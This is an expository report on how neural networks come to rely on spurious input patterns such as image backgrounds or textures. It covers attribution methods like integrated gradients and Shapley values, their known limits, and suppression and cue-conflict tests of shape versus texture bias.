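# Which input patterns a neural network relies on, and what transfer to new tasks shows about them

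## The question, the terms and one small example

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers closer to known correct answers. This procedure doesn't specify which properties of an input the answers should depend on, so a network can score well by responding to the wrong ones. Researchers have several direct ways to find out which properties a given network responds to. They also use indirect evidence, inferring that a network that does well on a new task must have learned the right properties on the old one. This report examines whether that inference is justified.

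Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a network could classify 95% of these pictures correctly from the background alone. Their network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test pictures but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and scene. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses the example, including a version for a model that takes both pictures and text, where the prompt contains an instruction to ignore the background.

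A network's accuracy on new images of the same sort as its training images does not show which patterns it relies on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new images made in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the accuracy of a small trained network fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had relied on location. They call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning one that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ from them in some systematic way. Their test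 worked because they had thought of location, but a photograph of a bird has many properties that nobody has thought of.

### Layers, features and readouts

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. One common function replaces negative values with zero. The layer's outputs for a given input are called its activations. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last layer outputs a score for each class.

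An input pattern is a property of the input that can vary and be tested for, such as an outline, a texture, a background or a word. A feature is a quantity inside the network that responds to some input pattern. It may be a single unit (one entry in the list of activations) or a direction (a fixed weighted sum of many entries). Papers often use "feature" for both input patterns and quantities inside the network, and a "spurious feature" is usually an input pattern, such as the watery background. Keeping the terms separate helps because much of the confusion comes from mixing up what is in the input with what is in the activations.

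The last layer, usually a linear one, is the readout, which turns features into an answer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) write the whole classifier as m = h ∘ e, where e computes the features from the input and h is the readout. Researchers can replace the two parts separately. In frozen transfer, they keep e as training on task A left it, discard h, and train a new readout on task B, so only the weighting of the features changes. In fine-tuning, training on B also changes some or all of the weights in e, so the features themselves may change too.

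### Relevant and spurious patterns

A relevant pattern, which many papers call a "core feature", is tied to the answer by the task itself, so it still predicts the answer when circumstances change. A spurious pattern predicts the answer in the training data but stops predicting it when circumstances change. In the bird pictures, the species determines the label, so the bird's appearance is relevant and the background is spurious.

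Both words are relative to a task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also used the bird data to predict the type of background, which swapped the roles of the two patterns. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give a less artificial example. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and one picture in it shows a person posing with their catch. The person counts as irrelevant only because "tench" is on the list of permitted labels and "angler" is not. For someone sorting holiday photographs, the person might be relevant and the fish irrelevant.

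They also depend on the range of circumstances considered. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, using signs such as a metal token in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Relying on this pattern worked reasonably well within the original hospitals and became a fault only when the scans came from elsewhere.

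Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, but that is a different distinction and does not solve this problem. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both vary with the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, yet as Bell and Wang point out, a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they surveyed, only 12 used a causal definition. Far more used definitions based on whether a pattern holds on new data (126) or is relevant to the task (104), and some used definitions based on whether a person would use the pattern or whether using it does harm. The papers that require patterns to hold on new data rarely specify which new data. The requirement cannot cover all possible data, because for any pattern one can construct circumstances in which it fails.

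Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". That seems right, but the distinction is still useful, because once someone has named the task and said which changes count, whether a pattern still predicts the answer is a matter of fact. In the bird example, the change that counts is reshuffling the scenes among the same kinds of bird.

### Four claims about one pattern

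Someone who says that a network "has learned" the shape of a bird could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They could mean that the network's features carry the pattern, so that one can read it out of the activations whether or not the network uses it. The usual check is a linear probe, a linear model trained on frozen activations to predict some property of the input. Or they could mean that the network uses the pattern, so that its output depends on it. The degree of that dependence is the network's reliance on the pattern. Measuring it takes an intervention, which means removing or altering the pattern and observing how the output changes.

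The other two claims involve more than a single network on a single task. A pattern is shared when the features of two networks both respond to it, which requires some way to match features between networks. It is reusable when a new readout can use the features, unchanged, to do another task that requires the pattern.

An output can depend on a pattern only if the activations leading to it vary with that pattern, so a network that uses a pattern must have some trace of it in its features. But a pattern can be present in the features without being used, since the readout can give a feature a weight of zero or one too small to matter. Sharing a feature is even weaker evidence of use, since two networks may both represent the bird's outline and still both answer based on the water behind it.

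### The c-and-s example

A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. Its input has two patterns, c and s. Each pattern is either +1 or −1, and so is the label. Pattern c always equals the label, and s equals it in 95% of training cases. Pattern c is like the bird, and s is like the scene.

The network's features are c and s themselves, which removes any question of how well it extracts them. Its readout forms a weighted sum and answers with the sign:

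answer = sign(0.2c + 1.0s)

There are only four possible inputs. The shares in the last column assume that the two labels are equally common.

| c (equals the label) | s | 0.2c + 1.0s | Answer | Correct? | Share of training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.2 | +1 | yes | 47.5% |
| +1 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 | no | 2.5% |
| −1 | +1 | +0.8 | +1 | no | 2.5% |
| −1 | −1 | −1.2 | −1 | yes | 47.5% |

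The network's answer equals s in every row because the term in c is never larger than 0.2 in size and cannot outweigh a term of size 1.0. The network is therefore right exactly when s equals the label, so its accuracy is the probability p that they match. In training p is 0.95, and the network scores 95%. When s is unrelated to the label, p is 0.5 and the network scores 50%, which is chance level. If s always contradicted the label, the network would score zero.

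The features carry c perfectly, and c would give the right answer every time, yet flipping c never changes the network's answer. Flipping c does change the sum that determines the answer, by 0.4, while flipping s changes it by 2.0. The network therefore uses c in computing the sum, but its answer does not rely on c at all.

Training on these data alone would probably not produce such weights if it ran for long enough. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies almost exactly this set-up, with one pattern that always equals the label and a two-valued one that usually agrees with it. The paper notes that one would expect a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training cases, to ignore the second pattern easily. The weights 0.2 and 1.0 are therefore stipulated, to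 imitate real networks' reliance on spurious patterns. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this reliance to two kinds of skew that a spurious correlation introduces into the data, one geometric and one statistical.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) adds to the explanation by separating a pattern's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment they drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and gave the circle four times as many pixels as the square. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied on the circle more than an optimal classifier would, even where the square was the better predictor. In simpler synthetic data, a large enough advantage in availability made networks rely more on the less predictive pattern than on the more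 predictive one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises, so the two quantities are not wholly independent. Backgrounds fill most of a photograph, so a network could plausibly give the scene a weight of 1.0 and the bird 0.2.

### The argument from transfer

Moving the stars and moons tested the same network, including its readout, in new circumstances. Transfer is a different test because the network first gets some new training, which changes at least its readout. Even so, success on a new task seems to be good evidence that the earlier learning was sound. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with schooling, where a pupil who has memorized a chapter can do well in a multiple-choice exam, while one who has understood it can apply it to unfamiliar problems. By this analogy, a network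 whose features transfer may have learned in the way the second pupil did.

Set out in steps, with R standing for some pattern of interest, the reasoning is this:

1. After training on task A, the network does well on task B with little new training.
2. B cannot be done well without pattern R.
3. The new training did not itself supply R.
4. So the features already carried R.
5. A network uses on A what its features carry.
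6. So it relies on R for A.

In the bird example, A could be the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds, B the task of naming the species of birds shown on a plain grey background, and R the shape of the bird. We would then conclude that the classifier had relied on the bird all along.

Step 4 follows from the first three, and step 6 from steps 4 and 5, so a critic has to dispute one of the premises. People seldom dispute the first, which is a measurement, although "well" and "little" are meaningful only in comparison with something, such as a network that never saw task A. Premise 2, that B has no shortcuts of its own, is much easier to challenge, because it is hard to know whether a task has shortcuts, as the stars and moons illustrate.

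Premise 3 is in doubt whenever the new training changes the features, as fine-tuning does. It is more secure when the features are frozen, although the new readout still learns from B's data how to weight and combine them. Most bird classifiers also start from weights already trained on ImageNet, and Izmailov and colleagues got good results on the bird task by training only a new readout on such features. So R may well have been in the features before anyone trained the network on A. Step 4 would then still hold, but training on A would not be the reason the features contain R.

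Premise 5 turns a claim about what features carry into a claim about use. Kirichenko and colleagues dispute it, arguing that networks often learn the relevant patterns but then answer mainly by the spurious ones. They also acknowledge earlier work on synthetic data in which networks failed to represent some predictive patterns at all. If networks generally dropped what they did not use, finding a pattern in the features would be decent evidence of use. The c-and-s network violates premise 5 by construction, so the premise is not true by definition. We need experiments to find out how often trained networks violate it.

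## How attribution assigns a feature or an output to parts of the input

To tell whether a trained network violates premise 5, we need to know what its output depends on. We can read this directly from the weights of the c-and-s network, but not from those of a network with millions of weights and many nonlinear layers. For such networks, researchers use attribution, which scores each part of a particular input by its contribution to the output. The parts may be pixels, patches of an image, or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map. Researchers often call this method "feature attribution", where "features" means parts of the input.

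### Four ways to compute the scores

Let f be the number to explain, such as a network's score for "waterbird", and let x₁ to xₙ be the parts of the input.

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel, so it takes little compute.

Occlusion replaces one part with a neutral value, such as a grey patch, and runs the network again. The neutral value is called the baseline, x′:

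occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. One chooses a baseline for the whole input, such as a black image, and moves from it to the actual input in a straight line, computing the gradient at many evenly spaced points. The score of a part is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the distance it travelled:

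IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from the theory of sharing costs among the participants in a project. Starting from the baseline, one switches the parts to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and records how much f changes when part i is switched. Its score is the average of that change over all n! orders:

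Shapleyᵢ = average over orders of [f(just after switching i) − f(just before)]

These scores are complete too, since the changes in any one order add up to f(x) − f(x′). Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts and far too many orders to try, so people use approximations. SHAP is the best known.

### Two small functions worked by hand

In the c-and-s network, we explain the sum 0.2c + 1.0s rather than the answer, which is its sign, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero and its gradient therefore can't show how much each input contributes. For c = s = +1 and a baseline of 0 for both, the gradient is 0.2 for c and 1.0 for s at every point along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each input changes by 1, so integrated gradients assigns 0.2 to c and 1.0 to s, which add up to the output of 1.2. The other three methods give the same numbers because the function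 is linear and the baseline is zero.

These scores use a baseline of zero, a value that neither c nor s can take. With a baseline of c = s = −1, the integrated gradients double to 0.4 and 2.0, the amounts by which flipping each pattern changes the sum. The original score of 0.2 for c reflects its contribution to the sum, even though the answer does not rely on c.

For f = min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, the gradient and occlusion both give a and b scores of 0, even though removing both inputs takes the output from 1 to 0. This function resembles a bird detector that can recognize a duck from either its bill or its feet, and whose score can't go above 1. At this input a + b is 2, so small changes to a or b don't affect the output and the gradient is 0 for both. Occlusion also gives 0 for both, because removing only one of them leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1.

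Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path a = b = α as α runs from 0 to 1. On this path the function is min(1, 2α), which rises until α = 0.5 and is flat afterwards. The gradient with respect to a is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The same holds for b, and the two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. The Shapley values are also 0.5 each, because whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing.

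The zeros correctly indicate that changing a or b alone would not change the output, but they don't mean that the network ignores both inputs. Language models have this kind of redundancy too. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests sentence scores by deleting source sentences from the prompt, and notes that a model can still produce plausible text from what it memorized in training.

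Integrated gradients and Shapley values also sometimes differ. The last column below uses an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero.

| Method | Question it answers | 0.2c + 1.0s at (1, 1) | min(1, a + b) at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this part changes slightly? | 0.2, 1.0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
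| Occlusion | How far does the output fall if this part alone goes? | 0.2, 1.0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the change builds up through this part if all parts move from the baseline together? | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | How much does this part add, on average, if the parts arrive in random order? | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

They call a preference between the last two answers "somewhat subjective". They instead argue for integrated gradients from axioms, such as completeness, that a good method should satisfy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the claims that these axioms uniquely identify the method, and proves corrected versions with different sets of conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles*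 (2025) says that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores. So when SHAP and integrated gradients agree about a network, neither is much of an independent check on the other.

### Describing an internal feature

The f in these formulas can also be an internal feature instead of the network's final output, and they then show which parts of an input drive that feature. Each calculation covers only one input, but a feature responds to many. Researchers therefore often run a large collection of images through the network, keep the ones that activate the feature most, and use attribution to mark the part of each image that activates it.

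Feature visualization constructs an input that strongly activates a unit instead of searching for one. Starting from random noise, it computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. A penalty usually keeps the result from developing patterns that no photograph contains.

Neither feature visualization nor looking at the pictures that activate a unit most reliably shows how much each pattern contributes to the unit's response. Suppose a unit computes 0.2c + 1.0s, where c stands for the bird and s for the water. Its response is highest when c = s = +1, so the top pictures show both birds and water, although the water counts five times as much. If most of the birds in the collection are on water, the top pictures for a unit that responds to water alone will look much the same. Feature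 visualization can avoid this problem because it isn't limited to combinations that occur in the collection, but its result depends on the constraint on c and s. If each may range from −1 to +1, both end up at +1. Fixing the length of the vector (c, s) instead makes c a fifth of s.

### A heat map shows where, not what

A part of an image usually carries several patterns at once. In the stars-and-moons task, a heat map that lit up the star would be consistent with any of the rules that fit the training images. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace of a heartbeat. The network could be responding to the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the interval that ends with it. To tell such patterns apart, researchers have to change one and leave the others alone, for example by removing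 an image's texture while keeping its outlines.

Attribution scores also don't show whether a pattern is relevant or spurious. *DBR* (2025), which describes a way to train language models to avoid shortcuts, computes integrated gradients for each word and treats the highest-scoring words as the shortcuts. But some words would score highest even in a network that had learned the task properly.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* also criticizes popular methods for giving importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the answer. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of an object plus the brightness of the lighting, x₂ is the brightness of the lighting alone, and the label depends on the object's brightness. A good network computes x₁ − x₂, so the lighting gets a weight of −1 and a substantial score even though it doesn't predict the label by itself. It seems to me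 that the score correctly describes what the network uses, and is wrong only if taken as evidence of what predicts the label.

 

*GECOBench* scores methods by the second standard, using texts in which the words that determine the label are known. Integrated gradients scored well above chance on these texts, but below a method designed to pick out statistical associations.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

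A heat map can look convincing without depending on the network's training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in an ImageNet classifier and smaller networks for digits and clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps as they went. Maps from the plain gradient changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which has no learned weights. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of the training set. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for its shuffled label.

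Randomizing the top layers made the signs of the integrated gradients scores unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible. The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by x − x′, which is the picture itself when the baseline x′ is black. A white digit on black therefore produces a digit-shaped map whatever the gradients are.

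*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges this criticism but still uses the test, and finds that one method's maps keep a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after randomization. Passing the test doesn't show that a method's scores are correct, because a method that depended on the weights but swapped the scores of c and s could still pass.

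### Can people find a shortcut they do not suspect?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with known faults. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They classified a network as reliant on a signal if adding it to images of other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the class trained with that signal, and as normal if no signal had this effect on more than 10%.

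On tagged hand X-rays, maps from the network that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Maps from a normal network on tagged images still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. No method worked reliably for the blurred background.

To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, the researchers compared the two networks' maps on images without it. They conclude that the methods fail here, but the figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the maps did differ (similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42), though that difference can hardly direct a user to a tag that isn't in the images.

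Their user study is better evidence. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who were not warned about spurious signals gave a network that relied on one a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them somewhat more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. Among people who were warned, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user has specified, and stayed at 3 with gradient maps. The warning also lowered the rating of a normal network from 4 to 3 when people saw only its predictions, so it probably worked partly by making people more suspicious in general.

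*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same problem and concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may reveal unsuspected spurious patterns. The difficulty remains that a person has to recognize what the explanation shows.

### What the scores cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if f is a sum of separate functions, one for each part of the input, each part gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

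A case with one input shows the idea. Let x = 1, let the baseline be 0, and consider three functions:

- f(x) = x
- f(x) = min(1, 2x)
- f(x) = min(4x, 3 − 2x)

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises the first function, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The score reflects the total change from the baseline to x = 1, so it doesn't show how the function responds to small changes around x = 1.

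The general theorem needs two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around x, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Then for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. It follows that no test based on the scores alone can tell two local behaviours apart better than guessing:

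specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the test's chance of being right when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity is its chance when the second holds, each taken for the worst model in the class. The test might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether the output was sensitive to an input, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods did better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method did much better than guessing. The image tests were harsh in treating single pixels as the parts, since few people want to know about one pixel.

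Several things escape the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. And one can always query the model directly, by changing the input many times and watching the output. If the output can't change faster than L times the input, then n random queries detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

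1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give 92% for a single input. For ten pixels varied together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Direct querying is therefore practical only if you already have a short list of patterns to check.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the inputs differently. Such differences may partly explain why, in *Signal or noise?*, maps from networks that differed only in their random starting point correlated at just 0.52. Networks with similar accuracy may actually use different parts of the trace, although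 the study treats the low correlation as a defect of the maps.

### Language models and recent tests

Most tests of attribution methods on language models delete words and measure how the prediction changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, distinguishes comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the top-scoring parts are removed, from sufficiency, the drop when only those parts are kept. The two measures can conflict. Suppose a model computes min(1, a + b), with a and b both equal to 1. A method that gives all the credit to a gets the worst score on comprehensiveness, because removing a changes nothing, and the best score on sufficiency, because a alone keeps the output at 1.

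*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in a softer version of these tests, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. The test keeps about eight words in ten for a method whose scores average 0.8, but only three in ten for one whose scores average 0.3, so the first method can look better just because more of the text remains. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that the expected share of words kept is the same for every method. With this change, their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness on Llama and Mistral models, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

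Attribution is also harder when a model writes out intermediate steps, because a word in the prompt can affect the answer through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through them and reports that this beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. These comparisons, too, used tests that alter the prompt.

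Altered text may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's response to it is then weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about images in 2017. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses it by defining scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within some tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs altered in those ways. When the intervention is deleting text, an ordinary model that never trained on text with gaps fails the second condition.

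Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied attribution to real mistakes by small open models in mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have returned the model to a correct response, then attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to parts of the prompt. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a clean pair. Attribution was informative for some of these failures, but not all.

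Attribution from internal features to an output can be tested the same way. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of steering, or pushing a network's activations along a feature, for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation for how much a feature matters was about 0.26 with a linear model and 0.28 with a small neural network. Their correlation for the direction of the effect was near zero with the linear model, while that model's plain weights reached 0.41. With the neural network, no method gave a significant result for direction.

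## Measuring reliance by removing a pattern or setting two patterns in conflict

Attribution scores explain one output on one input. To measure reliance across a whole task, researchers usually alter many inputs in the same way and record how the network responds. In a conflict test, they build inputs in which two patterns indicate different answers, and record which answer the network gives. In a suppression test, they remove or weaken one pattern and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. The two tests can lead to different conclusions about the same network, which partly explains a long dispute about whether image networks rely on shape or texture.

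### Both tests on the c-and-s network

The c-and-s network outputs the sign of 0.2c + 1.0s, which is always the sign of s. In a conflict test, which uses only inputs where c and s differ, the network's output therefore matches s every time.

Suppose a suppression test removes a pattern by setting it to 0. Without s, the sum is 0.2c, which is small but always has the right sign, so accuracy rises from 95% to 100%. Without c, the sum is 1.0s and accuracy stays at 95%. Neither removal lowers accuracy, so by that measure the network relies on neither pattern.

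Both results are correct. The conflict test compares the influence of the two patterns when both are present, while the suppression test measures how well the network performs with the patterns that remain. When s is removed, the network relies on c instead.

Another way to remove a pattern is to replace it with +1 or −1 at random. If we do this to s, the network still follows s, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

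| Alteration | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use only inputs where c and s differ | −0.8 or +0.8, with the sign of s | follows s every time |
| Set s to 0 | 0.2c | 100% correct |
| Set c to 0 | 1.0s | 95% correct |
| Replace s at random | 0.2c ± 1.0 | 50% correct |
| Replace c at random | 1.0s ± 0.2 | 95% correct |

So accuracy without s is 100% or 50%, depending on how we remove s. The result also depends on how much we weaken s. If we only shrink s to k times its normal size, the network follows s until k drops below 0.2, so a test that weakened s by three quarters (k = 0.25) would find no effect.

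Now suppose the patterns are fully redundant, with s equal to the label in every case. Setting either one to 0 leaves accuracy at 100%, but setting both to 0 leaves the network with no information about the label. As with the duck's bill and feet, a small loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the network ignored the pattern we removed. We can detect the redundancy by removing the patterns together as well as separately. A large loss is stronger evidence of reliance, provided the alteration did no other damage. A conflict test can show which of two redundant patterns has more influence, but only by using combinations that may never occur in ordinary inputs, where both patterns lead to the same answer.

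### The cue-conflict experiment

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether CNNs recognize objects by their overall shape or mostly by textures, such as fur or elephant skin. Many researchers had assumed that CNNs use shape, combining edges into parts and parts into a whole.

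The researchers began with something close to a suppression test, showing people and networks black silhouettes and line drawings of objects. The networks did much worse than the people. But the networks had trained on photographs and might do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture, so the researchers based their main claim on a conflict test instead.

For this they used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface appearance of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly. They then used style transfer to combine these pictures into 1,280 images, 1,200 of which had the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

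Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions were neutral between shape and texture. The score, usually called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In images made by style transfer, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The share was 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. When the researchers told another ten people to ignore shape and click on the texture, a substantial share of their answers still matched the shape. The networks preferred texture less strongly in a control that filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer.

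The preference comes at least partly from the training data rather than the architecture. The researchers created Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. Networks have much less need to use shape on ordinary ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary images. When trained on stylized images, it did so for only 10.0% of them.

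### Objections to the conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of how Geirhos and colleagues ran this experiment. One is that style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline along with texture. This seems right, because the original "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles standing side by side, and a network that labels it "bottle" could be responding to a bottle's shape.

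They also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so an image contains much more texture than shape. In the c-and-s network, this would be like doubling s before testing which pattern the network follows. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already tested the idea by replacing the background of each conflict image with white and then gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background came back.

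The other criticism is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. Telling participants to ignore shape does not rule this out if they still click on the same icons.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People's high shape bias may partly reflect textures they could not identify, but this can't explain why networks prefer those same textures. When CNNs could choose among all the ImageNet classes, they named the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so their shape bias is calculated from a minority of their answers. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it is the same for a network that recognizes 8%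 of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognizes 80% and 20%.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement image set from ten categories that people recognize easily by shape and ten that they recognize easily by texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this set, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But each picture in the new set contains only one of the two patterns, so the test measures how well a network recognizes each pattern alone, and the result depends on how hard the chosen categories are. The conflict test is still in use. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija and Hoemann, 2026) takes the texture bias of CNNs as established and reports 55% for an unmodified ResNet-50. With reported figures of 78%, 55% and 49%, it's hard to regard the preference for texture as a fixed property of the network.

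Knowing which pattern a trained network prefers doesn't show how training changed that preference. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) compared trained and untrained networks on unfamiliar shapes and textures. The trained networks gave more shape answers, so training had moved them towards shape, whichever pattern they ended up preferring.

### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

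Burgert and colleagues' deeper objection is that winning a conflict is not the same as being needed. They therefore took ordinary photographs and suppressed one kind of pattern at a time, with two methods for each:

- For shape, they cut the image into a grid of square patches and either shuffled the patches or rotated each one in place.
- For texture, they used Gaussian blur, which smooths everything, or a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but largely preserves strong edges.
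- For colour, they converted the image to grey or shuffled its colour channels.

To check that each method removed the intended pattern, the researchers measured texture and shape in 800 ImageNet pictures before and after applying it. They measured texture by fine detail (local variance and high-frequency energy) and shape by two measures of how well edges matched the original. Relative to a value of 1 for the original, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Gaussian blur left 0.35 and 0.66. Shuffling the tiles of a 6-by-6 grid left all of the texture and 0.18 of the shape.

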